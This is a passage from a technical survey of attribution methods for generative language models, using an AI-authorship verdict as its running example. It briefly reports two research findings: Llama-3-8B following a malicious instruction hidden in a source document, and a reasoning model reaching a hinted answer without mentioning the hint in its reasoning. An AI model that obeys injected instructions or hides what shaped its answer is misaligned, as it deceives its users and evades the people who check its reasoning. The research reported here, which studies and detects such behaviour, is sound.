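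*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If only the English prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Neither result is wrong, even though the model, the sentence and the attribution method (Integrated Gradients) are the same in both cases.

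### The five choices

Nguyen argues that attribution scores for a generative model have no definite meaning until the user makes five choices, which together form an attribution contract.

| Choice | What the user decides | Example for an authorship verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Which number to explain | Log-odds of "AI" against "human" |
| Fixed part | What stays unchanged and gets no credit | The model's written reasoning |
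| Target | Which part of the output to explain | The verdict, or the whole response |
| Generation process | How the model produces its output | One token after another |
| Eligible features | What can receive credit | The sentences of the essay |

A fixed token remains in the model's input, but the attribution method does not delete or vary it. The generation process matters because some language models don't generate text from left to right. A diffusion language model, for example, can start from a masked sequence and fill it in over many steps, so a user can also ask which step settled the answer.

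Mixing up two contracts leads to what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model summarises a document and inserts a false fact. An attribution map for the false word gives most of the credit to the preceding words of the summary, and the user wrongly concludes that the document played no part in the error. The map shows only which tokens helped to predict the false word. To find out what in the document led to the error, the user has to hold the earlier part of the summary fixed and make only the document eligible for credit.

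A contract specifies the question but leaves some details of the calculation open. Sarpong and Commey add choices such as the baseline and the distribution of altered inputs, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

### How much the choices change the result

Nguyen changed one choice at a time on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model. The model answered 120 factual questions in at most 16 tokens each, and Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to explain every token of the answers. When all earlier tokens were eligible, an average of 29% of the attribution went to the model's own earlier answer tokens, 25% to the question, 10% to the standing instructions, and 36% to formatting tokens, especially the one that opens the text, which draws attention in many models although it has no content.

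Holding the answer tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. So did switching between the logit (the raw number the model converts into a probability), log-probability and probability of the same answer token.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer tokens eligible or fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit or log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
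| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is surprising because the gradients of a probability and its logarithm point in the same direction at any given input. A plain gradient would therefore rank the tokens identically for both. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path on which the probability changes, so the two scores weight the points on the path differently.

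The method can also hold decisions inside the model fixed. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the actual input, the selection of subnetworks can change, which makes the score jump in a way the gradients don't capture. Nguyen measured the resulting error on 60 of the questions, as a percentage of the score change that the attributions should add up to. When the model selected subnetworks again at every step, the median error was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen froze the selection made for the actual input, the error was 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200.

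An error of this size is only weak evidence that a ranking is not useful. The rankings beat random orderings for 91% of the answer tokens in deletion tests and for 78% in insertion tests, which restore the top-ranked tokens first. A token's error correlated only weakly with its ranking's advantage over random order (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion). A user who rejected every ranking with a large error would therefore discard many good ones. These results come from one attribution method and very short answers, so the percentages may be quite different for a verdict that follows a page of reasoning.

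### "AI" rather than "human"

With a contrastive target, an attribution method explains why the model gave one answer rather than a specified alternative. Yin and Neubig showed in 2022, according to Nguyen, that this produces different and more interpretable attributions than explaining the answer alone.

The log-odds of "AI" against "human" are already contrastive. For one-token verdicts they also avoid the discrepancy between logits and log-probabilities. A model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by a common total, which cancels in the ratio:

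$$\ln \frac{p(\text{AI})}{p(\text{human})} = z_{\text{AI}} - z_{\text{human}}$$

Here $z$ is the logit of each verdict. The contrast is the same number whether the user starts from logits or log-probabilities.

Explaining the log-odds between two answers also removes credit for anything that favours both equally. Suppose the prompt includes the instruction "Answer AI or human", and the model gives "AI" a probability of 0.90 and "human" 0.09. Without the instruction, the model would usually start a full sentence, so the probabilities fall to 0.002 and 0.0002. The instruction therefore raises the log-probability of "AI" by 6.1, far more than any weak cue could. But the log-odds of "AI" over "human" are 2.3 in both cases, so the instruction correctly gets no credit for the choice between them.

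An explanation has to compare the output with the alternative the user is asking about. A stock phrase may be strong evidence for "AI" rather than "human" but barely help to distinguish "AI" from "AI-polished", since a human draft polished by AI could contain it too.

### A verdict after written reasoning

When a model writes its reasoning before its verdict, a user can score the verdict with the reasoning held fixed, score the reasoning and verdict together, or alter the essay and have the model regenerate both. An artificial example shows how much the results can differ.

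Suppose a model always writes one of two lines of reasoning, one concluding that the essay sounds like AI and the other that it sounds human. It writes the "AI" line 90% of the time with the essay's cues in place and 10% of the time with them removed. Whichever line it writes, it then gives the matching verdict 99% of the time, without using the essay again. In the response to be explained, it wrote the "AI" line and answered "AI".

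| Approach | Model score | With cues | Without cues | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, reasoning fixed | Log-odds of "AI" | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Reasoning and verdict together | Log-probability of the response | −0.1 | −2.3 | 2.2 |
| Regenerate both | Log-odds of "AI" over all responses | 2.1 | −2.1 | 4.2 |

When the reasoning is held fixed, the attribution score measures what the model used after writing it. The cues score zero because the reasoning already contains the conclusion they led to. The zero is correct for that last step, but a teacher could mistake it for evidence that the essay's wording was irrelevant.

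Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, found the same problem in practice. They had Qwen-3 8B retrieve facts scattered through a long text, either directly or after written reasoning, and traced its correct answers back to their sources. The reasoning received about 80% of the attribution, rising to over 90% as it grew longer. The share of essential input tokens ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10%, even though the ranking excluded the model's own tokens.

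Scoring the whole response instead shows what in the essay made that particular response likely. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the log-probability of a stored response under the original prompt with its log-probability when the tokens to be explained are masked, then divides the difference among those tokens. A typing error that made an "AI" response less likely would get a negative score. On one deletion measure, DeltaTrace was the best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks.

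This approach's weakness is that it also explains the wording of the reasoning. If the reasoning quotes a phrase from the essay, deleting that phrase could make the quotation a thousand times less likely, whether or not the phrase affected the verdict. The log-probability would then fall by 6.9, which would far outweigh a cue that contributes 0.15.

Regenerating the response shows whether the model would have reached the same verdict about a different essay, which is usually what a writer wants to know. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can't be tested with the original reasoning held fixed. The researchers gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning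 the hint. They then removed the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning and let the model finish 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual rather than a jump at one sentence. The hint had influenced many small steps, so its effect remained in the text after the hint was removed.

Macar and colleagues also studied yes-or-no decisions on whether to interview a job applicant. They changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a different ethnicity and gender. On average, the kinds of sentence that appeared in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect, although the mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. An attribution that held the reasoning fixed would miss that part of the effect.

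### Tracing credit back through the reasoning

Regenerating text takes a lot of compute, so several methods instead estimate how influence passes from the prompt through the generated text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes one called CAGE. It first uses an ordinary attribution method to score how much each earlier part of the text, prompt or generated, influenced each generated token or sentence. Next, it sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the credit for each generated token or sentence adds up to 1. Finally, it passes the credit on generated text back to whatever influenced that text, until all of it reaches the prompt.

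For example, suppose a reasoning sentence owes 0.7 of its credit to essay sentence P and 0.3 to essay sentence Q. The verdict owes 0.9 to the reasoning sentence and 0.1 directly to P. Direct attribution gives P 0.1 and Q nothing. CAGE gives P 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73 and Q 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If the matrix $A$ holds all the direct shares, the total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

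where $I$ is the identity matrix and each higher power adds paths with one more step.

Walker and Ewetz added CAGE to five attribution methods and tested it on four small models, using fact retrieval, maths problems and questions that require several facts. CAGE improved the deletion scores in all 80 comparisons they report for the main models and datasets. The average gain was 16% on the maths problems and 11% on the other two tasks.

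Two of its design choices are awkward for judgements made from many cues. Walker and Ewetz drop negative influence because passing it along the graph makes the values unstable. As a result, a typing error that counted against "AI" gets no credit. The shares also always add up to 1, so a prompt that barely affected the verdict receives as much total credit as one that determined it.

Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, reduces computation time by treating a whole span of text as one target. It finds which reasoning tokens influenced the answer, then makes a second pass to find what influenced those tokens. For a 5,000-token response, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest existing method they compared took more than 38 minutes.

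Methods that follow only the strongest paths can miss influence spread across many weaker ones. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, give an example from a model that reasons about images. The decisive evidence, a patch showing an officer's cap, ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct attribution, 51st when they followed the strongest path through the reasoning, and 2nd when they added up all the paths. This is only one example, but weak cues in an essay might well influence a verdict in the same way, each through several remarks in the reasoning.

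*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that removes each sentence of the prompt and the reasoning in turn and measures the change in the log-probability of every later sentence. A user could see that an essay sentence led to a remark in the reasoning, which in turn led to the verdict. With 40 essay sentences and 20 reasoning sentences, this takes about 60 runs, without generating new text. But because AttriCoT removes one sentence at a time, it too gives redundant cues a score of zero.

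Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, improve the attribution of a single generated token. HETA measures how much information flows from an earlier token to the target, then multiplies this by the average of two other measures. The first is curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, which can reveal influence where the gradient is zero. The second is how much the model's predictions change when the earlier token is masked. On one faithfulness measure, HETA scored 10.3 for GPT-J on a test of long-range dependencies, compared with 2.05 for the best rival. It is slower than its rivals and needs more memory, particularly on long texts.

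HETA has other limits when used to explain an authorship verdict. It explains the verdict token after the reasoning has been written, so it can still attribute the verdict to the reasoning instead of the text being judged. Its scores are never negative, so they don't distinguish cues for "AI" from cues for "human". Its formula also uses only the curvature within each token's own embedding, so it doesn't use curvature to measure how two tokens interact, though this is possible in principle.

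### When the output is random

Models usually sample their responses at random, so the same essay can receive different verdicts. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that Shapley values then lose local accuracy, the guarantee that the attributions add up to the total change in score. In the sum of all the Shapley values, the score of each partial text is both added and subtracted, and the two normally cancel. If the model generates a new response each time, one verdict may be "AI" and the other "human", which leaves a remainder.

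Generating one response per partial text and reusing it restores the guarantee that the scores sum exactly. It also makes the model look more consistent than it is, because one chance result stands for all the responses the model might have given. Averaging several responses reduces the noise, but the sum is still not exact if each average uses fresh samples. Two other guarantees, equal credit for equal contributions and zero for a unit that contributes nothing, hold only for the sampled scores, so a cue with no real effect can still receive credit by chance.

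Naudot and colleagues illustrated the trade-offs by asking GPT-4.1 mini to diagnose patients from lists of symptoms, with each symptom as a unit. Attributions from the reused responses were consistently close to those from fresh sampling, while those from removing one symptom at a time agreed with them less consistently. They warn that the many runs required become less practical with reasoning models, which generate a long text each time.

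Measuring the effect of a weak cue takes many more responses. In the earlier example of forty equal cues, removing one lowers the probability of "AI" from 0.953 to 0.945. If a user regenerates 100 responses for each version and counts the verdicts, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points, roughly four times the effect. Reducing the standard error to half the effect takes more than 7,000 responses per version. Removing twenty cues at once lowers the probability to 0.5, which is easy to detect with 100 responses per version.

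It takes less compute to stop the model's reasoning early and force a verdict, whose log-odds the user can then read without sampling. *Thought Anchors* (2025) points out that if the model regularly writes a decisive sentence late in its reasoning, forcing an answer before that sentence hides the importance of the steps that lead up to it. Switching the reasoning off gives exact log-odds for a one-word verdict, but the model may use different cues when it answers immediately.

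## Words, passages or concepts: choosing the units that receive scores

An attribution contract lists the features that can receive credit. For an essay, these might be words, sentences, paragraphs or properties of the whole text, such as its tone. The choice matters because a weak cue can show up in units of one size but not in units of another.

### Units that are too small or too large

Suppose an essay has 750 words in 40 sentences, and one 19-word sentence adds 0.15 to the log-odds of the label "AI". If the effect is spread evenly over the sentence's words, each adds only about 0.008. With a standard error of 0.03 per score, the sentence's effect is five times the error, but each word's effect is only about a quarter of it. Scoring words also takes more computation, since removing one unit at a time requires 751 runs of the model for words and 41 for sentences. Deleting a single word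 can also create a new cue, because the gap may look like a human slip.

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with prompts that ask a model to write code. In one example, token scores are spread so thinly that a developer can't tell which requirement mattered. The paper's tool, FeatureSHAP, instead calculates Shapley values for meaningful parts of the prompt, such as the task description or a single constraint. It takes a few seconds and needs much less computation than scoring tokens, and a survey of 37 practitioners found its explanations useful. The researchers tested it by inserting irrelevant material that left the model's output unchanged, and FeatureSHAP correctly gave that material scores near zero. But a weak cue would usually leave a one-word verdict unchanged too, so this test can't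 show whether a method detects weak cues.

Large units have the opposite problem, because they mix cues that raise the score with cues that lower it. If a paragraph contains a stock phrase that adds 0.7 and a typing error that subtracts 0.7, it scores zero. A reader would conclude that the paragraph was irrelevant, although it contains two fairly strong cues.

### ContextCite: random deletions and a sparse fit

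Sentences are a common compromise. *ContextCite*, the 2024 method for tracing a model's statement to its sources, uses them in four steps:

1. Split the source text into sentences.
2. Draw random masks that keep each sentence with probability one half.
3. For each mask, calculate the probability $p$ that the model gives its original statement, and convert it to $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Fit a linear surrogate to these scores with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero.

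With $n$ masks and $d$ sentences, the lasso chooses the constant $b$ and the coefficients $w_j$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(s_i - b - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j z_{ij}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 if mask $i$ keeps sentence $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

On news summaries and two question-answering benchmarks, ContextCite needed only 32 masks to match or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. In one example with 98 sentences, two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and their combined effect was close to the sum of their separate effects. The method is also good at finding a single strong cue. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in a document and Llama-3-8B followed it, ContextCite ranked the instruction first in 90 of 91 cases. It predicted the effects of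 new deletions less accurately when the units were words instead of sentences. *ContextCite* suggests that this may be because a statement depends on many individual words, or because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

Later work has used ContextCite mainly as a baseline or a component. *SelfCite* (2025), a paper on models that cite their sources, reports that ContextCite's average citation score (F1, which combines precision and recall) rose from 64.3 with 32 masks to 68.9 with 256. A model fine-tuned on ContextCite's output scored 65.7. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite repeatedly to trace influence back through an AI agent's conversation. It stops the model from attending to a passage instead of deleting it, so the rest of the text keeps its position. Each attribution takes 64 runs of the model, compared with one for attention-based methods.

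### What the lasso does to weak cues

*Tokengeist* uses the same penalty as the original, $\lambda = 0.01$. For an additive judgement and many independent masks, the lasso moves each coefficient towards zero by $\lambda$ divided by the variance of a mask entry. That variance is ¼ if the entries are left as ones and zeros, so the shift is $4\lambda$, and the coefficient of any cue with a smaller effect becomes exactly zero.

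| Units | True effect of each | Lasso, λ = 0.01 | Lasso, λ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 sentences with equal effects | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 400 words with equal effects | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 strong sentences | 1 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 35 weak sentences beside them | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |

At the usual setting, the forty equal cues from the earlier example remain, although their total shrinks from 6 to 4.4. With a penalty four times as strong, all forty disappear. A user might well increase the penalty this far to get a shorter list, and would then find no cues for a judgement that depended on all forty. If the same evidence is split among 400 words, they all disappear even at the usual setting.

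The R² test on unseen masks would detect an empty explanation, because a surrogate with no cues predicts the same score for every version of the text and so has an R² of zero. The test is less sensitive to shrinkage, since the surrogate with forty coefficients of 0.11 still has an R² of 0.93.

A lasso fit to 32 masks can normally have at most 31 non-zero coefficients, so at least nine of the forty cues would get zero, and which ones would be largely random. Ordinary regression would recover all forty effects from 41 suitable masks if the judgement were exactly additive and the user could read the log-odds directly. The lasso saves computation when only a few units matter, as in ContextCite's own tasks. For an authorship verdict, it is safer to run the model on more masks and use ordinary regression.

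### MExGen: from coarse units to fine ones

Another way to save computation is to start with large units and divide only the important ones. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, MExGen, which first scores paragraphs or sentences. It then rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1, and selects up to $k$ units whose rescaled scores reach a threshold. It splits these into phrases or words, keeps the other units whole, and scores the mixed set again.

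MExGen can calculate the scores in several ways, the simplest of which is to remove one unit at a time. C-LIME fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but uses only five to ten masks per unit, removes no more than two or three units at once and applies no penalty. L-SHAP estimates Shapley values by removing only units close to the one being scored.

The researchers ran deletion tests on summaries and question answering, removing up to a fifth of the text. They measured the area under the curve of the resulting change; a larger area means the method found influential text sooner. C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP, the standard SHAP method for long texts, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On Llama-3-8B's answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, C-LIME scored 56.4 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. Removing one unit at a time did almost as well as C-LIME, at 54.9. Methods score higher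 on this measure when they find strong units early, so it reveals little about weak cues. If forty sentences of equal length had equal additive effects, every ranking of them would have the same area.

The following example shows how the search can miss cues. It applies MExGen's rule to four paragraphs of an essay, with the log-odds of "AI" as the model score.

| Paragraph | Cues | Score | Rescaled score |
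|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One stock phrase (+0.9) | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | A stock phrase (+0.7) and a typing error (−0.7) | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | Two typing errors (−0.3 each) | −0.6 | −1 |
| 4 | Six weak cues (+0.05 each) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues set the threshold for splitting a unit at about ⅓ for a small summarisation model. For larger models they split the top quarter of the units. Under both rules, only paragraph 1 is split here. Paragraph 4 keeps its total of 0.3, but the reader doesn't see what makes up that total. A passage with enough weak cues of the same sign would be split. For example, twenty cues of 0.05 would put paragraph 4 ahead of paragraph 1. However, because the threshold is relative to the highest score, one decisive sentence elsewhere in the essay could still prevent paragraph 4 from being split.

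The cues in paragraph 2 cancel out, so they are lost completely. Paragraph 3 is not split into smaller units because the rule favours high scores, and cues that count towards "human" lower the paragraph's score. An earlier version of the method, by Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), ignored the sign of the score when selecting units and would have split paragraph 3 too. With the current version, a user can select units by hand or repeat the search with the sign of the log-odds reversed.

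C-LIME also misses redundant cues because it limits how many units it removes at once. If any one of four cues is enough for the verdict, removing three of them changes nothing, so C-LIME gives all four a score of zero. ContextCite removes all four in one out of 16 masks, which is frequently enough to detect them.

MExGen can also explain models that return only text, by measuring how similar each new response is to the original. This works for summaries, where small changes to the input often change the wording. It fails for a one-word verdict, such as "AI", that rests on weak cues, because the model gives the same answer after any single removal and every unit gets a score of zero.

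### Units chosen by people

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also points out that MExGen can miss important text in units that did not score highest, and questions whether fixed units such as sentences suit every task. The CafGa tool lets users choose the units. A user can start with sentences, mark any phrase as a separate unit and recalculate the Shapley values. The tool then shows the results of deletion and insertion tests, which provide some check on faithfulness.

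In one example, GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who disliked raw meat. Scoring whole sentences showed roughly where the evidence was. When the user separated the phrases stating that steak tartare was the restaurant's only dish, measured faithfulness rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

Boyle and colleagues had ten people, six of them with experience of machine learning, create explanations for five kinds of task. Four experts then compared these with automatic explanations of the same answers and chose the most helpful. They preferred the human-made version 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. The advantage was largest (75%) for questions that required several facts, where people could separate the facts neatly.

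This study was small, and it measured helpfulness, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Its tasks were also ones where a person can usually see what the relevant evidence should be. A teacher examining an authorship verdict would probably mark the clichés and hedges and leave everything else in large blocks. If the model had relied on a cue the teacher hadn't thought of, that cue would remain mixed with others in one of those blocks.

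It isn't clear that readers want finer units. In a 2024 survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, 56% preferred explanations that mixed sentences and phrases to explanations with sentences alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Sum-of-Parts: scores for groups

All these methods give each unit its own score, whatever its size. *Sum-of-Parts* proves that for some functions no set of such scores can be fully accurate, and that scores for overlapping groups can be. It studies self-attributing networks, which are built so that their output is a sum of contributions from parts of the input:

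$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\theta(x)_i\,h(x_{G_i})$$

$G_i$ is a group of features, $h$ is the prediction from that group alone, and $\theta(x)_i$ is the group's weight. The group's contribution, $\alpha_i$, is the prediction multiplied by the weight. If every group contains one feature, the network gives ordinary single-feature scores.

To measure accuracy, *Sum-of-Parts* starts with an empty input and inserts a set $S$ of features. The insertion error is the gap between the true change in the target function $f^*$ and the change that the contributions predict:

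$$\text{InsErr}(S) = \Bigl|f^*(x_S) - f^*(0) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S}\alpha_i\Bigr|$$

A group counts only when all its members are present. The deletion error is similar, but it starts with the full input and subtracts a group's contribution as soon as any member is missing. The total error is the sum of the errors over every possible set.

For example, suppose polished vocabulary (B) adds 1 to a model's score if the essay also has uniform paragraphs (A), and another 1 if it has tidy endings (C). None of the three has any effect alone. The score is $x_A x_B + x_B x_C$, where each $x$ is 1 if the cue is present and 0 otherwise.

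| Cues present | True score | Best single-cue scores (B = 1) | Groups AB = 1, BC = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, A, C, or A and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The single-cue scores in the table have a total error of 2, and no other choice of three scores has a lower one. Scores for the two groups, which overlap at B, have no error.

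*Sum-of-Parts* generalises both results by expressing the search for the best single-feature scores as a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. Any valid solution of the program's companion problem, called its dual, gives a lower bound on the error. The insertion bound applies to a sum of two overlapping products, as in the example, and the deletion bound applies to one product of all the features. A further theorem shows that group scores can reduce both errors to zero for any polynomial, a sum of terms in which features are multiplied together. If the terms involve $m$ different groups of features, $m$ group scores are enough.

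The researchers calculated the bounds for up to 20 features and conjecture that they grow exponentially. The bounds are on the total error across every possible set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each new feature. The fitted curves grow more slowly, by about 94% per feature for deletion and 22% for insertion, so the average error per set falls. For a product of 20 features, the smallest possible total deletion error is about 185,000 across 1,048,576 sets, an average of 0.18, compared with 0.25 for a product of two.

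*Sum-of-Parts* describes the difficult features as "highly correlated", but its proofs depend on features being multiplied together, which can happen whether or not they are correlated. The bounds therefore apply to configural judgements, in which the effect of one cue depends on others. In an additive judgement, each term contains one feature, so each group has one member and single-feature scores have no error. This is true regardless of how many cues there are or how often they occur together, so the forty equal cues don't need grouping.

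Redundant cues are configural, but the theorem is less useful for them. If any one of ten cues is enough, writing the rule as a polynomial takes 1,023 terms, one for every non-empty combination of cues. An explanation with that many groups would be unreadable.

### Learning the groups

*Sum-of-Parts* builds a self-attributing network from an existing model, which it leaves unchanged. A trainable component forms up to 20 groups of input features, each containing the 20% of features to which it gives the most attention. The existing model then makes a separate prediction from each group, with all other features masked. A second trainable component gives each group a weight, often zero, and the output is the weighted sum of the predictions. Training requires only the correct answers, not labels for the groups.

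The researchers compared this with 14 other ways of producing self-attributing models, on two image tasks and one reading-comprehension task.

| Task | Original model | Sum-of-Parts | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (error rate) | 9.7% | 26.7% | 30.6% |
| Maps of cosmic matter (squared error) | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Reading comprehension (error rate) | 31.8% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

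Sum-of-Parts was the most accurate self-attributing model on both image tasks and tied for first on text. Its performance on photographs stopped improving at about five groups. The groups often matched meaningful objects, including the voids and clusters that cosmologists look for in maps of matter. To check whether the choice of groups alone gave away the answer, the researchers showed a second network only the masks for the photographs, and it did no better than chance.

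The contributions add up to the new network's output, so they explain it exactly. But the new network makes nearly three times as many errors on photographs as the original, so its explanations may not describe how the original model reaches its judgements. Training the components also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out closed frontier models. For a fixed model, the alternative is to search for groups of cues that interact.

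### Concepts as units

Some cues, such as uniform sentence length or a detached tone, have no specific location in the text. The unit for these cues has to be a concept, and removing it means rewriting the text. To test sentence length, a user could ask a language model to vary the lengths while keeping the content, then compare the log-odds of "AI" for the two versions.

In 2024, Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried a mild form of rewriting, in which another model replaced each deleted word with one that fitted the sentence. They saw no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement, such as an empty string. Rewriting might have a clearer advantage in authorship judgements, where a gap could count as evidence, unlike in the summarisation and question-answering tasks they used.

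Changing only one concept is difficult. Joining two short sentences adds a conjunction and removes a full stop. Making a formal essay casual changes its vocabulary, contractions and sentence lengths. If the log-odds then fall, the user can't tell which change was responsible.

When a language model rewrites an essay to change one feature, it may also add AI phrasing, which can mask the feature's effect on an authorship judgement. Suppose the log-odds that an essay is AI-written are 3 for the original, 2.9 for a version with varied sentence lengths, and 3.5 for a paraphrase by the same model that keeps the original lengths. Varying the lengths appears to lower the log-odds by only 0.1 when compared with the original. But rewriting alone adds 0.5, so the reduction is 0.6 when compared with the paraphrase.

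The control works only if both rewrites introduce the same amount of AI phrasing and the effect of that phrasing doesn't depend on sentence length. A user can check part of this by measuring other properties of each version, such as vocabulary and punctuation, and discarding rewrites in which they have changed too much. Editing by hand avoids the AI phrasing but may introduce human cues. Some concepts can't be separated even in principle. For example, a text can hardly become more concise without becoming shorter or saying more. When concepts can vary separately, a factorial design can estimate the effect of each by changing several of them in planned combinations.

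## Finding cues that act in combination

Scores for groups of cues can describe a configural judgement exactly, but only if the user knows which cues to group. Interaction search looks for these groups in a fixed model by running the model on many altered versions of one text.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" both sound negative, but together they express praise. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the following scores for "positive" when the other words stay in place.

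| Words kept | Model score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "never" | −1 |
| "fails" | −2 |
| Both | 2 |

The interaction between the two words is 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 5. Each word lowers the score when it appears without the other, but their Shapley values are 1.5 for "never" and 0.5 for "fails", so a list of importance scores would show both as mildly positive.

The definition extends to any set of units $S$:

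$$I(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L)$$

An interaction is the part of the joint effect of a set of units that remains after subtracting what all the smaller subsets contribute. Its order is the number of units in the set, so a pair's interaction has order 2 and a single unit's own effect has order 1.

The formula measures the interaction when every unit outside $S$ is missing, but cues may combine differently when more of the text is present. An interaction index therefore averages the same quantity over many contexts. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) describe a family of such indices in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. The Banzhaf interaction index weights all contexts equally, while the Shapley interaction index weights all context sizes equally, so nearly complete and nearly empty texts get more weight.

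### Too many combinations to list

Twenty units have about a million subsets, and a user can score them all if the model is small. Each additional unit doubles that number. Thies and colleagues calculate exact indices by brute force only up to 25 units, which have 34 million subsets. An essay split into 40 sentences has 1.1 trillion subsets.

Ignoring large combinations helps only for a while.

| Units | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of five |
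|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 15,504 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | 658,008 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million | 8.3 trillion |

According to Kang and colleagues, earlier benchmarks tested interaction methods on at most about 20 units. A user could list every pair of sentences in an essay, but there are too many groups of five words to list.

### How SPEX searches without a list

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, assumes that only a few combinations matter and chooses its masks so that the scores reveal which ones. One string of ones and zeros, the mask $m$, marks the units that stay in the text, and another, $k$, marks the units that belong to a combination. SPEX writes the model score as a Fourier expansion:

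$$v(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{\langle m, k\rangle} F(k)$$

Here $\langle m,k\rangle$ is the number of units in the combination that the mask keeps. The coefficient $F(k)$ is added if that number is even and subtracted if it is odd. Every score function on $n$ units can be expanded this way, with $2^n$ coefficients. In the example, the coefficients are −0.25 for the constant, −0.75 for "never", −0.25 for "fails" and 1.25 for the pair. A combination's Banzhaf interaction index is its coefficient multiplied by −2 once for each unit it contains, so the index for the pair is $(-2)^2 \times 1.25 = 5$.

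Kang and colleagues prefer these coefficients to $I(S)$ because $I(S)$ amplifies small errors. For five units, $I(S)$ adds and subtracts 32 scores, so if the errors in the scores are independent, the error in the total is almost six times the typical error in one score. A Fourier coefficient is an average over masks, so errors tend to cancel.

Calculating all the coefficients would take $2^n$ runs, so SPEX measures sums of them instead. It gives each unit a random tag of eight bits. Each of the 256 possible eight-bit strings defines one mask, which keeps a unit if the string and the unit's tag both have a one in an odd number of positions. A Fourier transform of the 256 scores yields 256 sums, or bins, and each of the $2^n$ coefficients falls into one bin. A single unit's bin is labelled with its tag. A pair's bin is labelled with a string that has a one wherever the two tags differ, so if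 "never" has the tag 10110010 and "fails" has 00110001, the pair falls into bin 10000011. If a bin contains only one large coefficient, the bin's sum is close to that coefficient.

The sum doesn't show which combination the coefficient belongs to, because a huge number of combinations share each bin. To identify the combination, SPEX repeats the 256 masks but flips a chosen set of units in each one, removing those the mask kept and restoring those it removed. The coefficient's sign changes if the flipped set contains an odd number of the combination's units, so each flipped set shows whether that number is odd or even.

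Flipping one unit at a time would take 1,000 such questions for 1,000 units. SPEX needs only 55 because it uses a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, to choose which units to flip together. The code also tolerates some wrong answers, which occur when small coefficients in the same bin change the sign. With the settings Kang and colleagues chose, basic decoding succeeds if the number of units in the combination plus the number of wrong answers is at most five, so it can identify a pair despite three wrong answers.

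SPEX does all this with three independent sets of tags. When it decodes a coefficient in one set, it subtracts that coefficient from the corresponding bins in the other two, which may leave another coefficient alone in its bin. It repeats this until it can decode no more coefficients. The surrogate is the Fourier expansion restricted to the decoded combinations.

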